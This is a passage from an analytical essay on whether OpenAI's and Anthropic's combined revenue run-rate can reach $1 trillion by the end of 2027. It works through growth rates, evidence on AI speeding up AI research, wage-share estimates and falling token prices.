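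The effect on the trillion-dollar path is still large. To stay on that path, the labs need a combined $196 billion or so at the end of December. Suppose that OpenAI's gross figure moves in step with its net one. If OpenAI had met its plan, it would have supplied about $95 billion, and Anthropic could have supplied the rest by growing 11% a month in November and December. With OpenAI at $68 billion, Anthropic has to reach $128 billion, which requires 26% growth in each of those months.

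If the labs miss the December figure, they can still catch up by growing faster afterwards. One disappointing quarter at OpenAI doesn't ruin the forecast, but several more would. If OpenAI was still at $68 billion on 30 November and Anthropic grew by 14% in November, as in October, their total was about $160 billion. They would then need to grow by 15.1% a month to the end of 2027. If Anthropic instead grew by 7.6% in November, they would need 15.4% a month.

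The stall weakens the case for $1 trillion more when that case is based on recent growth. If OpenAI grows 21% a month and Anthropic 7.6%, the two labs reach $1.2 trillion. They reach $294 billion, the level they are supposed to be at in March 2027, if OpenAI stays flat and Anthropic still grows 7.6% a month. The projections differ only in the period used to measure OpenAI's growth, which is July to September for the first and October to November for the second.

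### How the letter divides the work

OpenAI would have to grow this fast if Anthropic kept growing at 7.6% a month, but Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that it will. In the base case that 虎嗅网 reports, Anthropic grows from $81 billion to between $600 billion and $780 billion by the end of 2027, which requires growth of 15.4% to 17.6% a month.

OpenAI then has to supply much less, only $220 billion to $400 billion, which requires growth of 8.1% to 12.5% a month from the end of September. The growth OpenAI expected for the fourth quarter, 11.9%, would have been near the top of that range.

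These are the calculated growth rates for several ways of dividing $1 trillion, counting both labs gross. The last column assumes that OpenAI's gross run-rate was still $68 billion at the end of November:

| Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2027 | Growth needed at Anthropic | Left for OpenAI | Growth needed at OpenAI from 30 September | Growth needed at OpenAI from 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
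| $226 billion | 7.6% a month | $774 billion | 17.6% a month | 20.6% a month |
| $512 billion | 14.1% a month | $488 billion | 14.0% a month | 16.4% a month |
| $600 billion | 15.4% a month | $400 billion | 12.5% a month | 14.6% a month |
| $780 billion | 17.6% a month | $220 billion | 8.1% a month | 9.5% a month |
| $932 billion | 19.1% a month | $68 billion | none | none |

OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, which raised the monthly growth rate it needs by 1.5 to 3 percentage points in every case where it has to grow at all. In the letter's base case, it now has to grow 9.5% to 14.6% a month for thirteen months. The lower figure is slightly above its average monthly growth for 2026. If its revenue is counted net, starting from $50 billion, the range is 12% to 17%.

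The amounts left for OpenAI are minimums. Aschenbrenner forecasts "more than" $1 trillion, so he may well expect OpenAI's share to exceed $400 billion. The reported versions of the letter give no separate figure for OpenAI. Still, the base case shows that his forecast can be right without OpenAI growing anywhere near 21% a month.

One projection to compare with OpenAI's part comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027*, which reports unverified figures that put the company's revenue at $105 billion. If that means revenue earned during 2027, and OpenAI grows steadily through the year, a starting net run-rate of $70 billion would lead to about $140 billion at year's end, and a start of $50 billion would lead to about $175 billion. The lower start gives the higher finish because OpenAI would have to grow faster to earn the same total. Converting to gross in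 the same proportion as September's figures gives a range of about $190 billion to $240 billion.

That could be enough if Anthropic reaches the top of the letter's range, but it would fall well short if Anthropic reaches only the bottom. The projection was reported on 1 December, three days before the news of the stall, so it may already be too high.

The forecast therefore depends mainly on Anthropic, which has to grow for fourteen months at a rate slightly above that of October, its best month since July. It has grown much faster than that before, but when it was far smaller. A 15.4% monthly increase is $1.4 billion on a run-rate of $9 billion and more than $12 billion on $81 billion, and by late 2027 it would be about $80 billion.

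Aschenbrenner argues that AI progress will speed up enough to make the required growth possible. October's revenue gives this some support, but revenue in August and September gives it very little.

### What will test the path

Anthropic is now a public company and must report every quarter. Its first annual report is due by 31 March 2027, because US rules give newly listed companies ninety days after the end of the financial year. It will probably announce its results some weeks earlier. Reports on the first three quarters of 2027 are due by the middle of May, August and November.

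The rules require recognised revenue, and Anthropic may choose whether to go on publishing a run-rate. Recognised revenue will do as a test, because it closely matched the run-rate in the third quarter. The following figures are calculated from October's $81 billion, first at the recent average of 7.6% a month and then at the 15.4% to 17.6% that the letter's base case needs:

| Quarter | Report due | Anthropic's revenue at 7.6% a month | Anthropic's revenue in the letter's base case |
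|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2026 | by 31 March 2027 | $21.8 billion | $23.5 billion to $24.0 billion |
| January to March 2027 | mid-May 2027 | $27 billion | $36 billion to $39 billion |
| April to June 2027 | mid-August 2027 | $34 billion | $55 billion to $63 billion |

The annual report will be a weak test if it contains only recognised revenue, because the two cases differ by about $2 billion in the fourth quarter and one unusually good or bad month could hide that. A run-rate for 31 December would be more useful because it would be about $94 billion at the recent average and $108 billion to $112 billion in the base case. By the May report, the gap in quarterly revenue should be about $10 billion, which is too large to be explained by timing.

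A low revenue figure in May wouldn't strictly refute the forecast, which relies on growth accelerating later in the year. If Anthropic's first-quarter revenue were $27 billion, its run-rate at the end of March would be about $117 billion. It would then have to grow about 20% a month for nine months to reach even the bottom of the base case.

OpenAI's revenue will be harder to track because the company is still private and declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run-rate. It plans to go public in 2027, and its S-1 would be the first chance to check its revenue against accounts and see how much passes through partners. Before then, the figure to watch for is its run-rate at the end of December, which investors in its current funding round will presumably want to compare with the promised $70 billion.

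The labs would publish their accounts for the last quarter of 2027 in early 2028. On the steady path, those accounts would show about $220 billion of combined gross revenue. If neither company publishes a run-rate for the end of the year, the accounts will be the best evidence of whether the labs reached $1 trillion.

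## Why the letter expects $1 trillion

Lab revenue has grown about fourfold a year while AI improved at a fairly steady pace, and Aschenbrenner expects 2027 to bring about three years of improvement at that pace. If revenue growth speeds up in proportion to AI progress, the $1 trillion forecast is cautious, because reaching it would require AI to improve only about 18% faster than before. That assumption is doubtful, because by October 2026 Anthropic's models seem to have been improving almost twice as fast as before, yet the two labs' revenue had been growing more slowly since August.

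### The trend before any acceleration

Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. His 2024 essay was based on the trends in both. He estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, according to 凤凰网. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper on how fast AI could improve its own software, uses the same rate and counts each tenfold increase as one year of progress.

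Aschenbrenner puts revenue growth over the same period at about fourfold a year. Figures that You and Bye collected for OpenAI and Anthropic support this as an average, though no single period matches it closely:

| Period | Combined run-rate | Growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

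From the start of 2024 to August 2026 the average was about 4.4-fold a year.

If the labs' annual revenue run-rate grew fourfold each year, it would be about $750 billion at the end of 2027 and would pass $1 trillion in mid-March 2028. Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore requires growth to accelerate slightly.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

He expects far more acceleration than that because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. Much of his evidence is about how heavily the labs use their own models. For every hour that an Anthropic researcher worked at the end of August, AI agents worked 19 hours, up from 0.2 hours in February, according to 虎嗅网. 晓静 reports that agents at OpenAI's research division now do about eight days of work for each human working day, up from 0.7 days in May 2025. Anthropic's engineers each deliver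 more than 45 times as much code as in 2024, and employees at the leading labs roughly double their token use every month.

None of this measures how much faster AI is improving. An agent can spend 19 hours on work that a researcher would have skipped, and more code is useful only if it leads to better models. Aschenbrenner concedes in the letter that researchers who write 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips and some of the work depends on human judgement. He thinks these limits will slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

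The best evidence comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, which spent several months investigating Anthropic from the inside. 晓静 reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier pace in October 2026, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It also reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

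Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves more weight than the counts of agent hours because it concerns what the models can do, but its wide range matters as much as the central figure.

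Anthropic has said something similar in its IPO filing, where careless claims can be costly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company as saying it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines this as twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, reads its findings as showing that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

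### What three years of progress would require

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the current speed-up shows how much more he needs. 晓静 reports that he puts algorithmic progress at two to three times its earlier pace and overall progress at 1.5 to 2 times. Those two ranges fit together if hardware is still improving at its old pace and each half of the trend counts equally:

overall speed = (hardware speed + algorithm speed) ÷ 2

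If hardware grows at its old pace and algorithms improve at two or three times theirs, the formula gives an overall speed of exactly 1.5 or 2. Algorithms would have to improve at five times the old pace, averaged over all of 2027, to reach an overall speed of 3 without faster hardware growth. His full range of two to six years of progress would require algorithms to improve at three to eleven times the old pace.

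So the median forecast requires algorithmic progress to about double in speed again, early enough in the year to raise the year's average. Hardware can't easily provide part of this speedup, because Aschenbrenner expects that AI will design chips and robots will build data centres only from 2028.

In his forecast, Aschenbrenner assumes that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. According to 凤凰网, he acknowledges in the letter that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data. The dates therefore follow from his choice of curve.

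Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Half by June 2027 isn't an outlandish extrapolation from that. But leading work under supervision is different from doing it unaided. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that Anthropic's highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%. If Aschenbrenner's "fully automate" refers to that level, there is no trend to extrapolate yet.

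Narayanan also doubts that automating tasks, even all of them, would cause a sudden jump in progress. He argues that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, though a year ago many people expected output to explode at that point. He expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks because it is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over. Human speed would then still limit the whole process.

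This is a strong objection to forecasting from agent hours or shares of code. It is weaker against METR's estimate, because a moderate gain might look like a near doubling in the pace of improvement. Narayanan's software teams and Anthropic's researchers could both be going somewhat faster. His argument makes the next step, from two times the pace to three, less likely.

Forethought modeled whether AI researchers that improve their own software could keep speeding up even with a fixed stock of chips. In its model, this depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if that number is above one and gradually slows if it is below one. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate makes sustained acceleration slightly more likely than not, but the range includes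 values at which progress would slow.

### From progress to revenue

Aschenbrenner's "naive" model turns years of progress into revenue. The reported versions of the letter give no formula for it, but another of his numbers points to one. He argues that investors who expect Anthropic to be at $120 billion to $200 billion by the end of 2027 are assuming only 0.3 to 0.6 of a normal year of AI progress. Anthropic is at $81 billion. If revenue grows fourfold for each year of progress, it reaches $120 billion after 0.28 years of progress and $200 billion after 0.65, close to both of his figures. The model therefore seems to be:

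future run-rate = present run-rate × 4^(years of progress)

A year of progress is the exponent, so each additional year multiplies revenue again. Starting from $149 billion, the formula gives these results for different amounts of progress by the end of 2027:

| Years of progress in the fourteen months | Growth | Combined run-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | $298 billion |
| 1.17 (the old pace) | 5-fold | $751 billion |
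| 1.37 | 6.7-fold | $1,000 billion |
| 2 | 16-fold | $2,384 billion |
| 3 | 64-fold | $9,536 billion |

To fit 1.37 years of progress into fourteen months, the labs would have to move 18% faster than their old pace. Even a speedup of 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, would be enough, and would take their run-rate to about $1.2 trillion. On this model, the revenue forecast hardly depends on recursive self-improvement, so it could come true even if Aschenbrenner turned out to be badly wrong about superintelligence.

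The last row doesn't match the $6.3 trillion that the letter derives from three years of progress. Getting to $6.3 trillion from $149 billion takes 42-fold growth, or about 3.5-fold for each year of progress. Aschenbrenner probably fitted a curve to past revenue instead of starting from the latest figure. For example, the exponential curve that best fits You and Bye's figures for the starts of 2024, 2025 and 2026 rises 3.8-fold a year. It reaches only $106 billion at the end of 2026, and $5.7 trillion after three more years of growth. Aschenbrenner must have used somewhat different data, but this kind of calculation gets close to his result.

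He then reduces $6.3 trillion to about $2 trillion because businesses take time to adopt new tools. No reported version of the letter explains how he calculated the reduction. At fourfold annual growth, a cut of that size implies that customers' spending lags AI's abilities by about ten months of progress at the old pace. But in a year when AI improves three times as fast, that much progress takes only a little over three months. The $2 trillion figure would then give businesses about one quarter to test a new model, approve the spending and change how their staff work. Software developers may manage that, but banks and hospitals mostly won't.

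### Does revenue follow capability?

The formula assumes that revenue rises by the same multiple with each year of progress, however large the labs become. Its predictions were fairly accurate until August. If AI progressed 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast in the first part of 2026 as it did before October 2025, the baseline in METR's estimate, the formula predicts that revenue would grow at a yearly rate of 8-fold to 14-fold. Revenue actually grew at a yearly rate of 7.5-fold, slightly below that range but much faster than in 2024 or 2025. AI progress and revenue growth sped up in the same year, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

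Since then the formula has predicted far too much growth. By each lab's own method of counting, combined revenue rose from $105 billion in August to about $131 billion at the end of October. That is roughly threefold to fourfold growth per year, depending on the exact date of the August figure, while the formula still predicts 8-fold to 14-fold. OpenAI's revenue was flat in November, which widens the gap.

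A delay between better models and higher spending could explain the slow revenue growth in autumn 2026. If customers take about a year to respond, that growth would reflect the ordinary pace of progress in autumn 2025, and this year's faster progress would raise revenue during 2027, which would help Aschenbrenner's forecast. But the same delay would have made revenue grow at an ordinary pace in spring 2026, when it grew faster than ever. Ten weeks is also a short period, and a shortage of computing capacity or a poorly received model could hold revenue down for that long even if the relation between model progress and revenue still holds.

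You and Bye mention a more lasting reason for the relation to weaken. It is natural to doubt that companies approaching the size of the world's largest firms can keep growing threefold or fourfold a year. A lab with $10 billion of revenue can quadruple it by winning customers who haven't tried AI, but a lab with $250 billion needs its existing customers to find much more for AI to do.

How much weaker could the relation get before the forecast fails? This depends on how fast AI progresses:

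| Revenue growth per year of progress | Progress needed for $1 trillion | Speed needed, compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.4 years | 1.2 times |
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 times |
| 2-fold | 2.7 years | 2.4 times |
| 1.5-fold | 4.7 years | 4.0 times |

With AI progressing at 1.9 times the old pace, revenue since August has grown between 1.75-fold and 2-fold for each year's worth of progress at the old pace. If that continued, the labs would need progress at 2.4 to 2.9 times the old pace to reach $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner's median of three times the old pace would be just enough, but METR's 1.9 would not. The forecast could still come true if the link between progress and revenue weakened or if progress sped up only modestly, but it is unlikely to if both happened.

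Economists have seen earlier technologies improve faster than the economy could absorb them. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they expect AI to affect output with "long and variable lags", so they suggest a baseline of 4% to 5% annual economic growth and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years.

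Their argument doesn't refute the trillion-dollar forecast. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $1 trillion is less than 1% of it, and companies could find the money by spending less on other things. The naive $6.3 trillion is much harder to reconcile with slow adoption, because businesses would have to redirect about 5% of world output to two companies in little more than a year.

### A share of white-collar wages

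Aschenbrenner also reaches $1 trillion in two ways that don't rely on the fitted curve. The first compares the labs' revenue with the wages of the world's office workers, which he puts at about $30 trillion a year. According to 虎嗅网, 2% of those wages would be $600 billion. If AI revenue from all office work were as large relative to wages as it already is in programming, it would be $3 trillion.

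Revenue equal to 2% of wages would fall $400 billion short of the forecast, which requires 3.3%. The labs' current $149 billion is about 0.5%, although part of that comes from consumers and is unrelated to wages.

Programming is the letter's main evidence that the share can rise so far. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI revenue from coding is about $90 billion a year, or 15% of what American software, IT and data science workers are paid. But he compares sales with wages in one country, while the labs sell their models worldwide. If the $90 billion includes foreign customers, AI's share of programmers' pay worldwide must be below 15%. He may have allowed for this, because his $3 trillion is 10% of white-collar wages rather than 15%.

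If all $90 billion of coding revenue goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, everything else they sell brings in about $59 billion. If coding revenue tripled by the end of 2027, revenue from everything else would have to grow about twelvefold for the total to reach $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner thinks other office work will follow programming by 12 to 18 months, which would put it at the end of 2027 roughly where programming was in the second half of 2026. That timing fits the forecast well if other professions adopt AI the way programmers did.

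A narrower estimate of the wages exposed to AI gives reason to doubt this. *AI能赚多少钱，取决于能从人类工资池里拿走多少*, an article by 赵 on a Chinese financial news site, describes a calculation by the broker Sinolink Securities. Its analysts combined US pay data for 830 occupations with measures of how much of each job AI can do. They estimated that, of $10.83 trillion in US wages, $1.45 trillion is exposed to AI based on how people actually use it, and $5.68 trillion based on what it could do in theory.

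The gap between theoretical and observed exposure varies widely by profession. In computing and mathematics, theoretical exposure is 87.6% and observed exposure is 35.3%. Law's theoretical exposure is also high, at 78%, but law isn't among the three fields with the highest observed exposure. According to 赵, programmers have well-defined tasks and quickly find out whether their work succeeds, while lawyers must judge strategy and answer for the outcome. Better models will not remove a lawyer's legal responsibility, so law may not follow programming within 12 to 18 months, or even within several years.

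The Sinolink analysts treat the $1.45 trillion as an ideal upper limit on AI revenue at today's capabilities and rates of use. They expect the real limit to be lower because AI costs less than the labour it replaces. In their example, a company might spend only $10,000 on AI to replace $100,000 of work. At that ratio, all the exposed wages in the United States would produce $145 billion of AI revenue based on observed use, and $568 billion in theory. Foreign customers would add to this, but the American figures alone leave much less room for AI revenue than 2% of $30 trillion suggests.

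The discount also changes what $1 trillion of revenue would mean for workers. If every dollar spent on AI replaced ten dollars of labour, the labs' customers would be replacing $10 trillion of work, a third of the world's white-collar wages, by the end of 2027. That would be an enormous shock to employment, but there is little sign of any shock so far. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect from AI on the US labour market in July.

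For the forecast to come true without such a shock, customers would have to pay the labs a price much closer to human wages, or use AI mostly for work that nobody was being paid to do. The second is quite plausible, since companies already run agents on checks and experiments that they would never have hired people for. But that spending would not come out of wages, so the $30 trillion wage bill would be little help in estimating it.

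### Fifty thousand heavy users

The other calculation is based on very few customers. If 50,000 users each spent $20 million a year on Claude, Anthropic alone would take in $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner means 50,000 people, though 凤凰网 describes them as corporate customers. The letter's chart shows the number of people, according to 晓静's caption, and 虎嗅网 relays his remark that they would be 0.03% of the American workforce, a comparison that makes sense only for individual workers.

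Aschenbrenner bases the $20 million figure on Anthropic's own researchers, some of whom already use Claude at about that intensity. He expects others to reach that level as companies move from single agents, which need frequent instructions, to what he calls highly persistent multi-agent systems. In such a system, hundreds of agents work like a department under a manager agent for days or weeks, and one person could keep all of them busy.

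The $20 million is what the researchers' usage would cost at the prices Anthropic charges customers, but Anthropic pays only what it costs to provide. At the gross margin of about 86% that the letter gives for selling access to its models, that is about $2.8 million. Letting a researcher use that much shows that Anthropic expects at least $2.8 million of benefit, but it doesn't show that an outside customer would pay $20 million.

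Aschenbrenner has a reasonable reply. Anthropic is short of computing capacity and can't sell whatever its researchers use, so the true cost of their usage may be close to the list price after all. But this usage gives Anthropic a better model to sell to everyone, a benefit hardly any customer would get. An accountant with hundreds of agents may produce excellent accounts, but they won't raise the firm's revenue nearly as much. Apple, one of the most profitable companies in the world, has revenue of about $2.4 million a year per employee, an eighth of what each heavy user would spend.

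OpenAI's usage suggests that even AI labs don't all need so much AI, since its researchers have as much reason as Anthropic's to use it heavily. 虎嗅网 compares spending of about $2.2 million per person per month at Anthropic, at list prices, with what appears to be the equivalent figure for OpenAI, $380,000. That is about $26 million a year per person at Anthropic and less than $5 million at OpenAI. At OpenAI's rate, about 220,000 people would be needed to produce $1 trillion a year, more than four times as many.

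Aschenbrenner's own fund is a better example of a paying customer. 晓静 reports that its spending on Claude once reached an annual rate of $23 million and had fallen to about $18 million by 18 November. The fund runs hundreds of Claude instances that share a task list, and its founder believes in AI as strongly as anyone in finance. Even so, the whole firm spends slightly less than the letter's forecast for one heavy user.

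## Whether usage can grow faster than prices fall

OpenAI and Anthropic have to increase their revenue 5.1-fold in a year to stay on the steady path to $1 trillion, and they are cutting prices. If the average price halves over that year, customers will have to use about ten times as much AI. Usage seems to have grown about that fast in the first nine months of 2026. Most spending data since the latest price cuts, in September, show usage rising a lot and revenue rising only slightly.

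Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to keep their prices up because he thinks self-improving AI research will widen their lead. Google's latest models are evidence against that, although businesses still spend most of their AI budgets on the strongest models.

### How much more AI customers would have to use

A lab's revenue is the average price of a unit of use multiplied by the number of units it sells:

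revenue = average price × usage

Labs usually measure usage in tokens, which are small pieces of text, and quote prices per million tokens. Revenue is price times usage, so if prices fall 20%, usage has to grow about 6.4-fold (5.1 ÷ 0.8) for revenue to grow 5.1-fold.

| Fall in the average price over a year | Usage growth needed for 5.1-fold revenue |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1-fold |
| 20% | 6.4-fold |
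| 50% | 10-fold |
| 65% | 15-fold |
| 92% | 66-fold |

A 65% fall would continue the pace of last spring and summer. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a company that handles card payments and bills for American businesses. Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in early September, a fall of 41% in roughly six months. Another six months at that rate would bring the total fall to 65%.

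Tenfold growth in usage has a recent precedent. 许超 (2026), in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that demand for tokens grew about 18-fold between December and late September, and demand for the most capable models half as fast. If that means ninefold growth for OpenAI and Anthropic, the average price of their tokens fell by about 55%, because their combined run-rate only quadrupled over the same months. Goldman's data come partly from OpenRouter, a marketplace popular with software developers, so they may not represent the labs' own customers. But they suggest that the labs' usage has already grown faster than prices fell during a steep decline, though the labs were much smaller then.

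### Tokens, tasks and ability

How fast prices are falling depends on what the customer is buying. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 implies three different rates.

According to *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026), Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Opus 5.5 than for its predecessor, Opus 5, but says that running costs are 40% lower. One reason for the difference is that it cut the price of cache reads by 60%. A cache read is text that the model has already processed and needs again, and AI agents generate a lot of it because they reread the history of a job at every step. A customer who spent half of the old bill on cache reads would save 40% from the price cuts alone. The new model may also need fewer tokens for the same work.

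Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most tasks. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to the price list Willison compiled that day, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. So the price of a token fell by 20%, the price of a finished task by 40%, and the token price of Fable 5.1's level of ability by 60%, apart from cached text.

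Over longer periods, the price of a fixed level of ability falls fastest. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some scores get cheaper much faster. The cost per question of achieving 75% accuracy on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test.

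OpenAI's own comparison is close to the 13-fold estimate. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model released in July, matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, which is a 17-fold fall.

A 13-fold fall in prices, the 92% in the last row of the table, would require 66 times as much usage only if customers kept buying the same level of ability. Many customers move up to a better model instead, and the best models have become more expensive. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a sceptical blog post from July, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output, and Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 and $25. By September the labs' top models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, both cost $10 and $50. The labs' average price will hold up if enough customers keep moving to the newest model, and will fall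 quickly if most decide that last year's ability is good enough.

Many companies made the second choice this summer. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Roytburg that businesses were setting cheaper models as the default for their employees. The most capable models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

### The price cuts of 22 September

OpenAI released two new models within about an hour and a half of Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol is a mid-priced model for coding and agents, and GPT-6 Luna is a very cheap one for simple, high-volume work. Both cost half as much as the GPT-5.6 versions they replaced, or less, and OpenAI had already cut those twice since July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported an 80% cut for Luna on 30 July, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a promotional price for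 Sol on 21 August. Working back from those percentages gives the launch prices:

| Price per million tokens, input / output | GPT-5.6 at launch in July | GPT-5.6 after the summer cuts | GPT-6 from 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

OpenAI cut Sol's output price by two thirds and Luna's by 92% in under three months. The August price was a promotion, but 吕 reports that OpenAI calls the September cut permanent.

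OpenAI says better caching and inference (running trained models) made the lower prices possible, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). It gave a similar reason in July in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), writing that the model had helped make itself cheaper to run and that the company was passing the gains on to customers. If costs fall as fast as prices, OpenAI can keep its profit margin, but it still earns less revenue per task, and the forecast is about revenue.

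OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cut prices. 许超 notes that the July cut came three days after the Chinese lab Moonshot published Kimi K3, a powerful model that anyone can download. In August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that both American labs were trying to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models.

### Spending after the cuts

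*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% from September to October, while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. Together these figures imply that token usage rose about 29%. Usage would have had to rise 45% to offset the same fall in price and still produce the 14.6% monthly revenue growth of the trillion-dollar path.

AI investors often answer such figures with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. They argue that if AI gets cheaper, customers will use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported this pattern in March, with prices falling, usage surging and Ramp's measure of corporate AI spending rising.

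In October the effect was barely visible. If customers always responded to price cuts as they did that month, halving the price would slightly more than double usage and raise revenue by about 5%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, suspects that the supposedly unlimited demand for computing may exist only when computing is nearly free. A month is a short time to judge, because a company that learns in late September that a model's price has halved may take until spring to build something with it. But if customers keep responding this weakly, most of the fivefold growth would have to come from AI becoming useful for more kinds of work.

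EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports a more extreme version of the same pattern. Paid token use rose 79% in a month, the average price fell 39%, and spending grew 8%, after growing 40% in October. EconoTimes doesn't name the source of its data, which evidently cover far more than the two labs. It singles out cheap Chinese models from Tencent and DeepSeek for higher usage. When customers buy many more cheap tokens, the average price falls even if no company changes its prices, so the 39% probably overstates how much cheaper OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became.

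Ramp's data are a good guide to the prices American businesses pay, but a poor one to the labs' total revenue. In October, Anthropic's best month since July, Ramp's data show spending on Anthropic's tokens up 0.5%, while the company's own filing shows its run-rate up about 14%. Both figures compare most of October with most of September, so timing doesn't explain the gap. Ramp also recorded almost no growth in token spending in August and September, although OpenAI's sales to businesses reportedly more than doubled over the third quarter. Many large companies don't pay their bills through Ramp, and Claude bought through Amazon or Google may appear there only as a cloud bill.

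### Whether a few labs can keep prices high

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on the labs avoiding a long price war. In the letter, he assumes they will, because the lab with the best AI can use it to speed up its own research and extend its lead over rivals. Customers who need the best model then have no other supplier.

Aschenbrenner has a good reason to expect the gap between a leading lab and its rivals to matter more if AI research accelerates. If the pace of research triples and a rival stays six months behind, it will lack what would be a year and a half of progress at today's pace, and its model will seem much worse by comparison.

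Investor Gavin Baker, who otherwise praised the letter, has raised the main objection to it. If several companies can offer similar models, competition will push prices down towards the cost of running them, and most of the gains from better AI will go to customers and computing suppliers. The technology could then progress as Aschenbrenner expects without the labs reaching $1 trillion in annualized revenue.

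Prices have a long way to fall before they reach that cost. At the letter's gross margin of 86%, $100 of Anthropic's sales costs about $14 to serve. If that cost stayed the same and competition reduced the margin, the labs would need far more usage:

| Gross margin | Price of work that costs $100 today | Usage growth needed for 5.1-fold revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | $100 | 5.1-fold |
| 60% | $35 | 15-fold |
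| 30% | $20 | 26-fold |
| None | $14 | 36-fold |

Even a 60% margin may be hard to keep. The economics writer Dan Davies, quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, doubts that AI companies can sustain such a margin indefinitely when their business customers watch prices closely and their fixed costs are large. A lab has already paid for training by the time it sells a model, so it gains from any sale priced above the running cost. This makes price cuts tempting, at least for a lab with spare computing capacity.

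EconoTimes reports that in November, while model prices fell, monthly rents for Nvidia's B200 chips rose by 10.9% at computing companies other than the largest cloud providers. This matches Baker's prediction about where the gains would go, but it is only one month's data, and a general shortage of chips would also raise rents.

Google is the hardest competitor to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's argument. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first, though only selected users could try it. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon to the public, and it ranked third overall, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) found that, as a coding agent, it scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2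 and Opus 5.5 at roughly half the cost per task. Aschenbrenner himself estimates that coding brings in most of today's AI revenue. If Anthropic's faster research were already widening its lead, the lead should be clearest in coding.

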